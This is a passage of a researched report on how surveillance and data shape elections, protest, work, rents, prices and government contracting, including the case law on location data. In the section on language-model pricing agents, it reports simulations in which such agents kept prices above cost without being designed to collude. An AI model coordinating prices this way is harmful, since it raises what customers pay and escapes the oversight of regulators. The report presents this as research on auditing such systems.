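Four years later, on 12 April 2026, Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority of its own and ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. Fidesz's privileged access to voters' data and its advantages in media and money were evidently not enough to protect it once enough voters wanted a change. The messages may still have won it some votes, since nobody knows how badly it would have lost without these advantages.

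### What would show an effect on results

To show that bad matching changed an election, researchers would need to know how many eligible people officials removed in each constituency, how many of them would otherwise have voted, and for whom. They would then compare the lost votes with the winning margin. Missouri offers one possible test, because some counties suspended citizens whom SAVE had wrongly flagged and other places refused. Researchers could compare turnout among the flagged citizens in the two groups. But the numbers are small, and the state restored many of these voters months before the midterms.

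The best evidence on the effects of campaign messages would come from an experiment that randomly assigned who received them. Without one, researchers could compare people on the government's contact list with similar people who were not on it. That comparison could be biased, because people who register early for a vaccine may already differ politically from those who don't.

Nobody appears to have produced such evidence for SAVE, India's revision or Hungary's messages. The Bipartisan Policy Center measured how often SAVE's flags were wrong, but not how many votes were lost because of them. DHS is better placed to help answer that question because SAVE stores voters' details and the result of each search.

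## Effects of surveillance on speech and protest

Between elections, people can put pressure on a government by criticising it publicly or protesting. Surveillance may weaken that pressure through a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech or action because they think they are being watched. Officials may also use what they learn to stop organisers before a protest begins. American police have run hundreds of number-plate searches connected with protests, but nobody can tell from the search logs whether the searches deterred anyone from attending.

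### A model of repression before protest

Digital technology helps protesters organise and helps governments watch them. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to work out what happens when it does both. The model has an authoritarian government and one opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, such as monitoring and censorship that stop opponents before they can organise. The group chooses how hard to organise, without seeing what the government has chosen. If prevention fails, the group may bring down the government, and its chance of doing so grows with its effort. Effort is a burden for both sides, and better technology reduces that burden for both.

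In Dragu and Lupu's model, a government represses more when it expects an opposition group to organise more, and the group organises less when it expects more repression. Better technology always increases preventive repression in this model, because it makes repression easier and because the government expects the group to find organising easier. Repression rises even if the technology helps only the opposition. The group's effort can go up or down.

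They illustrate this with a simple version in which each side's effort equals its chance of success, and the cost of an effort e is e²/2t, where t is the level of technology. Under these assumptions, the government stops the group early with probability t²/(1+t²), and a group that isn't stopped early wins with probability t/(1+t²). The table applies these formulas to five values of t.

| Technology (t) | Government stops the group early | Group wins if not stopped | Government falls |
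|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

Better technology endangers the government until t reaches about 0.58, after which each improvement makes it safer. The evidence can mislead, as the rows for 0.5 and 2 show. A group that manages to organise wins 40 percent of the time in both, so a researcher who studied only the protests that took place would see no difference, although the government is four times as likely to fall when t is 0.5.

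The model assumes that the government wants only to keep power with as little effort as possible, and it includes no courts. Dragu and Lupu suggest that effective legal limits would have the opposite effect to surveillance technology. They would make prevention harder, so governments would do less of it and more people would mobilise. Dragu and Lupu also discuss the old problem that frightened people hide their opinions from dictators. Augusto Pinochet, for example, was confident of winning the referendum he called in Chile in 1988, but he lost it.

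### Face recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to test whether surveillance reduces protest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make cameras look like a cause of unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this problem by using storms and rain, which affect whether people turn out but don't depend on police purchases.

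The economists collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with contracts between face-recognition companies and local police or other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) was one standard deviation higher, purchases from these companies were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when the economists used only the unrest that the weather helped to predict.

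They then asked whether earlier purchases changed what happened when the weather favoured unrest. The table shows the effect of having bought one standard deviation more of each technology.

| What the prefecture had already bought | Effect of favourable weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | about 25% smaller |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | about 60% smaller |
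| Police cameras alone | no reliable change |
| AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | no reliable change |

Weather that would normally add eight incidents would add about six in a prefecture with more police face recognition. The last row makes it less likely that the difference was caused by a competent local government that liked new technology. Past unrest didn't change the effect of the weather either, which is evidence against earlier crackdowns as the explanation.

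This is the strongest causal evidence available, but it is weaker than an experiment would be. Although the weather is close to random, the police chose how much AI to buy, and the forces that bought more may also have tightened control in ways the economists couldn't measure. The 25 percent figure is also imprecise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only by a loose standard. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

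They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the argument that AI makes rulers less dependent on a large staff, though a smaller police force could still include people who refuse orders.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the finding about cameras. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone were not reliably associated with a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, fewer protests took place within about 200 metres of cameras, though some may have moved a few streets away. These associations are weaker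 evidence than the weather study, but they suggest that recognising people reduces protest more than filming them does.

### Arrests and public spending

Under surveillance, protests may become rarer because people are afraid or because the police have locked up the organisers. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) provides evidence of more arrests. Dictators rarely know which citizens are determined opponents, so they spend money on welfare and public services to keep moderate people from joining them. Xu argues that once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

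Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that connects population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The government completed the project at different times in different counties, so Xu could compare changes in those that had the system with changes in those that didn't.

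Counties with the first phase later spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security, depending on the method. A second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. Each of these counties detained roughly 0.08 to 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. The proportional increase is large, but it amounts to only about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. A government can suppress protest with few arrests if it can identify the organisers.

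People who had never thought of protesting could also lose out, because the government no longer needed to buy their goodwill with welfare spending. In one calculation, annual security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more per county where the first phase was complete, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less.

Most of this system predates modern AI. The prisoner records, which human rights groups helped compile, are incomplete, and Xu measured arrests and spending, not protests. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared, but his data can't show whether this was because the police had already caught most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

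The fear that surveillance creates seems to wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) combined fieldwork in China with two national surveys that happened to coincide with pilot surveillance projects. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of disobeying. Adding more surveillance did not restore it. This matters less to a government that relies on arresting organisers, because arrests work even if nobody else is frightened.

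For *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), Xu ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to damage students' trust in other people or their view of the regime as legitimate. Survey answers are weaker evidence of what the students would do than observed behavior. If the finding holds more widely, a government can use software to watch people and cause less resentment than it would by using informers.

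### What carries over to democracies

A police force in a democracy can buy the same cameras and software, and probably learn as much from them, but it can't act on that information in the same way. Chinese police can detain someone for organising a peaceful march, and no independent newspaper will report the arrest and no independent court will order a release. Where courts and the press are free, such an arrest may lead to a lawsuit, bad headlines and a bigger march. The Chinese effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to how face recognition would affect protest in a country like France.

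Governments can punish opponents without arresting them if they have a searchable list of names and officials willing to use it. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's elected government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. In 2004 it distributed the list throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program. Researchers later found that the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5 percent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

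### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect in democracies concerns what people read. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the NSA's mass surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the disclosures to 2.2 million afterwards.

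A difference in averages could reflect a long decline, so Penney also used an interrupted time series. This method fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the two lines at the event. He found an immediate drop of 995,085 monthly views, more than 30 percent.

Views of the page on Hamas soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. When that page is excluded, total views drop immediately by just under 25 percent, and a trend that had been rising by about 41,000 views a month starts falling by about 26,000 a month. When it is included, the long-term trend doesn't change significantly. The evidence for a sudden drop is therefore fairly solid, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding that one page.

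The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only views from desktop computers, which were falling anyway as readers moved to phones. That could explain a gradual decline, but it poorly explains a sharp break in one month. An article republished by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that months of news about the NSA distracted people from terrorism, which is a better explanation. Penney's main figures can't rule this out. He compared the articles with other groups of pages, but the disclosures affected everyone, so he had no true control group.

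The dispute continued in court after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA. The government's statistician, Alan Salzberg, plotted views of each of the 48 articles separately. Penney replied in *Second Penney Declaration* (2019) that most of the lines were too small to see on a scale that ran to 600,000. His criticism of the chart is fair, but when all the articles are added together, a few popular pages can dominate the total.

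Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier found a 5 percent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures, according to The Signpost. Both studies found a decline, though this one was much smaller, so a modest chilling effect on reading seems likely. Neither study measured whether people spoke or protested less.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign of avoidance because it was higher than the answers to his other questions, but it is below the midpoint of 3. People may underestimate how much surveillance affects them, or the fall in traffic may have had other causes. Either way, surveys about hypothetical monitoring don't reliably show how large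 the effect is.

### Student visas and social media

A government can punish noncitizens for their opinions more easily than citizens, because it can cancel a visa without convicting the holder of a crime. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Senior officials told Axios that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other designated terrorist groups.

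Such a search has the same base-rate problem as any other risk score, and it could wrongly flag sarcasm, quotation and criticism of Israel's government.

Later that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the department might have revoked more than 300 visas. By August, the department was reporting more than 6,000 student visa revocations that year. It attributed most of them to overstaying or breaking the law, and 200 to 300 to support for terrorism, so the total doesn't measure how many people were punished for speech. The department's figures also don't show how many cases began with an AI flag.

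The best-known case, which did not require AI, is that of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel, had listed her before immigration officers arrested her on the street in March 2025. She spent six weeks in detention.

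The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrests and threats of deportation. At the trial in July 2025, a Homeland Security intelligence official testified that his staff had looked into more than 5,000 people, many of them named by Canary Mission, and written reports on 100 to 200 of them. The testimony shows how a ready-made list can influence whom an agency investigates, but it describes the work of analysts and doesn't show what the State Department's software did.

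On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. He found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had deliberately targeted noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech in order to frighten others into silence. He also held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens.

Noncitizen professors had told the court that they stopped activities such as attending protests, signing public letters and publishing their views. Sworn testimony about particular acts is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, but the plaintiffs chose the witnesses, so their accounts can't show how common such silence was. The professors had also seen arrests on television, which may have frightened them far more than the thought of software reading their posts. In October 2025, three trade unions brought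 a separate case challenging the social media monitoring itself.

### Protest and scrutiny under surveillance

Large protests still take place under heavy surveillance. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) describes how huge numbers of people joined Hong Kong's pro-democracy protests. The authorities responded with face recognition and online monitoring, but also with tear gas, arrests, mass firings and a harsh security law. Cameras and online monitoring did not prevent the movement from forming, and it is impossible to say how much they contributed to its defeat.

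In the United States, organisers estimated that nearly seven million people joined the "No Kings" protests on 18 October 2025, months after police had searched number-plate records in connection with earlier ones. Hungarian voters removed a government that had exploited their personal data. These cases are good evidence that surveillance doesn't make opposition hopeless, but weaker evidence that it has no effect, since nobody knows how many more people would have taken part without it. Organisers and students on visas also run much more risk than a citizen in a crowd of thousands.

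Cameras can expose officials too. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in 2020, the police first described his death as a medical incident during an arrest. A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes, and the video led to some of the largest protests in American history. AI could help journalists and lawyers search thousands of such recordings, as it already helps police do.

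But watching officials doesn't always protect the public from them. Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026) describes research on Chinese cities that track their grid workers, local staff who monitor households and settle disputes. The workers carry phones that record their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Their superiors receive this data and want them to watch residents more diligently. Cities that introduced this tracking had significantly fewer protests.

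## Employers, landlords, platforms and government contractors

Chinese grid workers can hardly refuse the phones that track them, but warehouse workers and tenants sign contracts and can, in principle, turn down the terms or leave. The risk of losing them to a competitor is a check on firms that treat people badly, but only if people can compare offers and afford to move.

AI can weaken this check without breaking any contract. A firm that has watched someone for long enough, or bought her records from a data broker, can estimate the lowest pay or highest price she would accept and then make an offer to her alone. She can't learn much by asking a colleague or neighbour, who may have received a different offer for reasons neither of them knows. If moving would cost a tenant $2,000, a landlord who knows this can charge her up to $166 a month more than the flat next door costs, and she still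 won't save money within a year by leaving.

### Measuring a platform's power over behaviour

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure such power without first defining a market or knowing its prices. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' behaviour that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

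Here n is the number of participants and f is any algorithm the firm could adopt. For each participant u, z(u) describes what she does now and z_f(u) describes what she would do under f. dist measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and the sum covers all participants. The investigator chooses which behaviour to measure.

A hypothetical delivery app has four couriers. The app is worth $50, $40, $30 and $10 a week more to them than their next-best option, and each extra evening hour costs a courier $10 in lost free time. They will therefore work up to 5, 4, 3 and 1 extra hours a week to keep their access. If the app demands more than a courier's limit, that courier works no extra hours.

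| What the algorithm demands | Extra hours worked by each courier | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour from everyone | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours from everyone | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.25 |
| 5 hours from everyone | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Each courier's own limit | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 3.25 |

If the app must make the same demand of every courier, its performative power is 2.25 hours. If it can set a separate demand for each courier, that rises to 3.25 hours. A rival app that reduced every courier's cost of leaving by $20 would cut the 3.25 hours to 1.5, and a perfect substitute would cut it to zero. Hardt and colleagues derive the same pattern in a more general model: personalisation increases a firm's power, and competition or outside options reduce it.

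The measure counts helpful changes as well as harmful ones. An app that persuaded couriers to drive more slowly would score highly, so a high score shows only that the firm could do a lot of harm if it wanted to.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for search engines. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. The top result received 43 percent of clicks in its normal position, but 24 percent after the extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

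Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is therefore at least 19 percentage points, since Google could rearrange the results more drastically. On pages with shopping boxes, moving the top result down one place, combined with the ads and boxes, reduced its clicks by 66 percent. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for similar conduct, in which Google demoted rival shopping services and displayed its own prominently.

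The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not be typical. The experiment also couldn't show whether users would leave if the results stayed worse for months. But a shop that depends on search traffic can lose almost half of it through a change its customers don't notice.

### Monitoring and paying workers

Employers have always watched their staff, and software lets them do it continuously. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, 90 percent of American managers said their firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across four European countries was 79 percent, and in Japan it was 40 percent. These totals include ordinary scheduling software, so they are a weak measure of how strictly firms supervise workers.

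Workplace monitoring can be very strict. In a 2023 decision penalising Amazon, France's data protection authority described how handheld scanners in the company's French warehouses flagged workers who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the previous one. The scanners also recorded interruptions as short as one minute.

A 2022 review by Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance on average. It slightly increased stress. Monitoring may still give an employer more power, since a detailed record makes it easier to find grounds for dismissing a worker. The same record could help a worker prove unpaid overtime, but only if she can access it.

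Software can also set pay separately for each job. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. Uber had introduced a system in 2023 that varied passengers' fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. Uber's median share of the fare then rose from about 25 to 29 percent, which on a £20 fare would reduce the driver's part from £15 to £14.20. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work.

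A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the pricing system caused all of this, and drivers who volunteer for such a study may be unusually dissatisfied. No driver could have seen the pattern from their own trips alone. The researchers found it because drivers had demanded their records under data protection law and pooled them.

### Rents from a shared supplier

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software for pricing rental flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software estimated how likely prospective tenants were to apply and current tenants were to renew, then recommended a rent. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it for about a third of one- and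 two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, as WSOC-TV reports.

When competing landlords use the same pricing software, the effect on rents can be similar to that of an explicit cartel, even though each landlord signs a separate contract and may never speak to the others. Suppose two landlords each let 100 flats at $1,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600, ten of its tenants leave for cheaper flats and its monthly income falls from $150,000 to $144,000. If both raise it, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so each landlord loses only three and its income rises to $155,200. Neither landlord would risk the increase alone, but software that advises both could recommend it to both.

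The government alleged that this was still illegal, because the landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and to use software they knew would align their prices. It also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. RealPage insists that its data had historically lowered rents, according to The Real Deal (2025).

Independent research partly supports both sides. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords using pricing software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in downturns, as efficient landlords would. But they concluded that the data fitted coordination better than independent pricing, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of some 4.2 million flats. The estimate depends on their model of how landlords would have behaved without coordinating.

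A federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, as Rico (2025) reports, paid no damages. The main terms restrict its software:

| Part of the system | New limit |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No confidential data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions |
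| Training the models | Competitors' data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Geographic detail | Existing models may distinguish states but no smaller areas |
| Limits on price changes | Must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own |
| Landlords' choice | RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who rejects a recommendation |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. Tenants also sued, and Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court approved settlements with RealPage and landlords worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The settlements cover people who rented from users of the software during a period of about seven years, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust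 Litigation (No. II)*. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about the size of the effect, the settlements equal less than four months of the extra rent.

The restrictions will probably matter more than the payment, but people disagree about how much. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as before. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the deal a "sham", arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The settlement removes the clearest advantage of a shared supplier, which is knowing what rivals charge and how full their buildings are, but thousands of landlords can still take advice from the same model.

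### Language models that keep prices high

Algorithmic collusion may not require sellers to share a supplier. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which pricing software sets prices above the competitive level although nobody designed it to collude.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every sale. In theory, each seller should keep undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. Older learning algorithms usually reached that price, though some needed millions of rounds.

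The prices language models set depended on how the researchers set up the models. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Other models received a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices with a probability for each. When two of these competed, prices fell towards cost. In some markets with one model of each kind, one set a high price and the other stayed just below it, so both charged more than cost.

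A regulator who read only the instructions given to such a model could therefore miss the problem. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must also examine what data the model sees and how often it sets prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, which points to a gap in what the law covers. The RealPage case concerned agreements and confidential data, but two models that watch each other's public prices may be able to coordinate without either.

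High prices may be harder to sustain outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences between sellers undermine coordination. An impatient seller, for example, gains more from undercutting its rival today than from keeping prices high next year. Sellers in real markets usually differ in such ways, but the differences would shrink if many of them bought the same model with the same settings.

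### A different price for each customer

A firm with no rivals to coordinate with can still use personal data to charge each customer the most they will pay. Suppose a ride costs a company $8 to provide, and three people would pay up to $10, $14 and $19 for it. If the company charges everyone the same price, it earns the most at $14. Two people travel, the company makes a $12 profit, and the passenger willing to pay $19 saves $5. If the company knows each person's limit, it can charge them that amount. All three then travel and the company's profit rises to $19, but the passengers keep none of the benefit.

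The economic case for individual pricing is that it can serve someone whom a single price would exclude. But it also moves the gains from trade to whoever has the data. Competition would limit this if the third passenger compared prices, because a rival could offer her a ride for $15.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began studying surveillance pricing in 2024. The FTC (2025) published early staff findings from documents supplied by six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The tools that staff examined ranged from setting prices for a group of stores to choosing promotions for one shopper. They could use data such as location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one example from the findings, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first.

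That example and the others are hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from publication because staff had not yet established the effects on prices. The findings are good evidence that firms can buy this ability, but they don't show how often firms use it or how much it costs customers.

Later evidence comes mostly from individual cases. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who found higher prices for the same New York hotel rooms when his browser appeared to be in San Francisco instead of Phoenix. New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they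 use personal data to raise some customers' prices and lower some workers' pay.

New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July 2026 and froze new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) reports that the law covers data from shop cameras and sensors as well as the internet. Maryland and Connecticut have similar bans. New York's city council approved one in November by 44 votes to 5, with exceptions for genuine discounts such as loyalty programmes.

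New York's maximum fine is $1,000 per violation. If a firm gains $2 each time it sets an individual price, that fine would deter it as long as inspectors could prove more than one violation in 500. That may be difficult because a customer sees only her own price and the firm can describe everyone else's as a discount.

### Palantir and dependence on a supplier

Governments also sign contracts they can't easily leave. Palantir, an American software company, connects an agency's separate databases and organises the data around people, vehicles or cases. Officials can then search all of it at once, assign tasks and build other applications that use it, including AI agents. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps select people for deportation and track their departure. Palantir also leads a £330 million project to connect data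 in England's health service. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which replaced 75 contracts.

Palantir says it doesn't collect, own or sell its customers' data, and in 2025 it denied reports that it was building a master database of Americans. The customer decides what goes into the system, who can see it and what to do with the results. This arrangement distinguishes Palantir from a data broker, and it means officials can't blame the software for a search they chose to run. But it doesn't settle what happens when the customer wants to change supplier.

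An agency comes to depend on a supplier gradually. It first converts its records to the supplier's format. Its staff then build their daily work around the new software, and after a few years the agency shuts down the old system and loses the people who understood it. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for $15 million a year, but switching would cost $40 million. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $23 million a year before the agency would save anything by leaving.

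New York's police department ran into this problem when it decided to replace Palantir with its own system. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that the police wanted Palantir to provide the analysis they had produced with its software, in a form the new system could read. The police said Palantir had not done so, while the company was concerned about exposing its intellectual property. The department owned its data, as Palantir's general position would suggest, but much of the value lay in the connections its analysts had drawn between records. The department still managed to leave, though its dependence on Palantir made the change harder.

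In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, whose ambition in 2021 was for the company to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch also cites the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who warns that trade secrets and investigative privileges can hide such systems from the public. Veitch goes further and argues that AI is beginning to escape the law altogether. The RealPage settlement is evidence against that, since it specifies even how old the training data must be.

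Agencies have strong reasons to hire such a company. Many have tried for years to connect incompatible databases, and a supplier that has already done this elsewhere may finish sooner and charge less. The Army expected volume discounts from combining its contracts. A single system can also record every search and restrict each official to certain files, which is hard to do with emailed spreadsheets. These controls help outsiders only if someone independent can inspect the logs, and they don't restrain the senior officials who decide who gets access.

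A government that builds its software in-house depends less on outside suppliers but may still need them. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes Consult, a tool the British government built to sort responses to public consultations. Civil servants wrote the application, but it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A government in that position can switch models fairly cheaply if its own staff hold the data, the code and tests to check whether a replacement works as well.

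## What privacy law and courts have stopped

An agency that can't easily leave its software supplier can still lose the legal right to use the software. Courts have stopped several government data systems this way, but often only after years of use. Some governments then passed a new law and built a similar system.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

European data protection law has a general rule, called purpose limitation, that requires anyone who collects personal data to state a purpose and use the data only in ways compatible with it, although statutes can make exceptions. The United States has no general equivalent. Its Privacy Act applies a weaker version to federal agencies' records and protects only citizens and permanent residents.

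A federal housing agency that wants to send claimants' addresses to another department needs each claimant's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The broadest exception covers any "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the data. The agency must describe the use in a public notice and accept comments for 30 days, but it can go ahead even if everyone objects. A court may still find that the purpose of the disclosure is incompatible with the purpose of collecting the data. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the two, since otherwise an agency could make any disclosure lawful by announcing it.

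Congress added rules for computer matching in 1988. Agencies that compare files to check eligibility for benefits, or to recover payments, must sign an agreement stating the purpose, the legal authority and the expected savings. Before cutting anyone's benefit, the agency must normally verify the match independently, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding. These steps could have prevented many of Robodebt's errors. But the rules only cover matching for benefits and federal payrolls.

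People who sue for damages under the Privacy Act rarely succeed. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, told the Social Security Administration that he had HIV so he could claim disability benefits, but hid it from the aviation regulator. Investigators found him by comparing the two agencies' records, and a district court held that the government had violated the Act. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that he could recover nothing for distress, because "actual damages" under the Act means financial loss. Most people whose records an agency shares unlawfully can't prove they lost money.

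The Act doesn't expressly let people ask a judge to stop an unlawful disclosure. Challengers usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Opponents of the expanded SAVE system used both laws to stop it for about three months.

### Location searches from Carpenter to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search, and a judge should issue one only if the police show probable cause. They may not need any reason to do things that don't count as searches.

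Two rules long kept most location data outside the protection of the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police could use a hidden radio beeper to follow a car on public roads, because anybody could have watched the car go by. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited both rules. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-tower records without a warrant, containing 12,898 location points. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. It left open whether a shorter period would count.

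The Court answered that question for phones on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google eventually gave them Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains how the majority answered the government's two main arguments.

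The government first argued that two hours was too short to matter. Justice Elena Kagan replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies." The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location feature. Kagan answered that when Google asked users to turn it on, the company didn't fully explain how much it collected and could warn them that their phones would not "work correctly" without the feature. She also thought that people carry smartphones to use their apps, so accepting an app's terms can't mean giving up constitutional protection.

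Six justices agreed that this was a search. One of them, Neil Gorsuch, would have reached that result by treating the location history as Chatrie's own papers. In dissent, Samuel Alito stressed that the data covered a short period, centred on a public place, and came from a feature that Chatrie had switched on.

Police who want an app company to hand over someone's location history, even for a couple of hours, will now normally need a warrant. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant. Timothy Carpenter also won his case, but his conviction stood for a similar reason. Google had already moved location histories from its servers to users' phones, so the same request to Google would now produce no data. The Court didn't decide whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid.

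### Why bought data largely escapes

The wording of *Chatrie* gives some support to agencies' view that they need no warrant for data they buy, because Kagan wrote that the intrusion occurs when police "demand the information". But she also held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they share with an app. That strengthens the argument that a person who accepts a weather app's terms has not agreed to let the police buy records of her movements, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

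Public bodies have used the gap for purposes other than criminal investigation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) describes a California county that used bought location data to track attendance at church services, closely enough to tell which building on the church's property people had entered. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for data from tens of millions of phones, partly to monitor curfew compliance.

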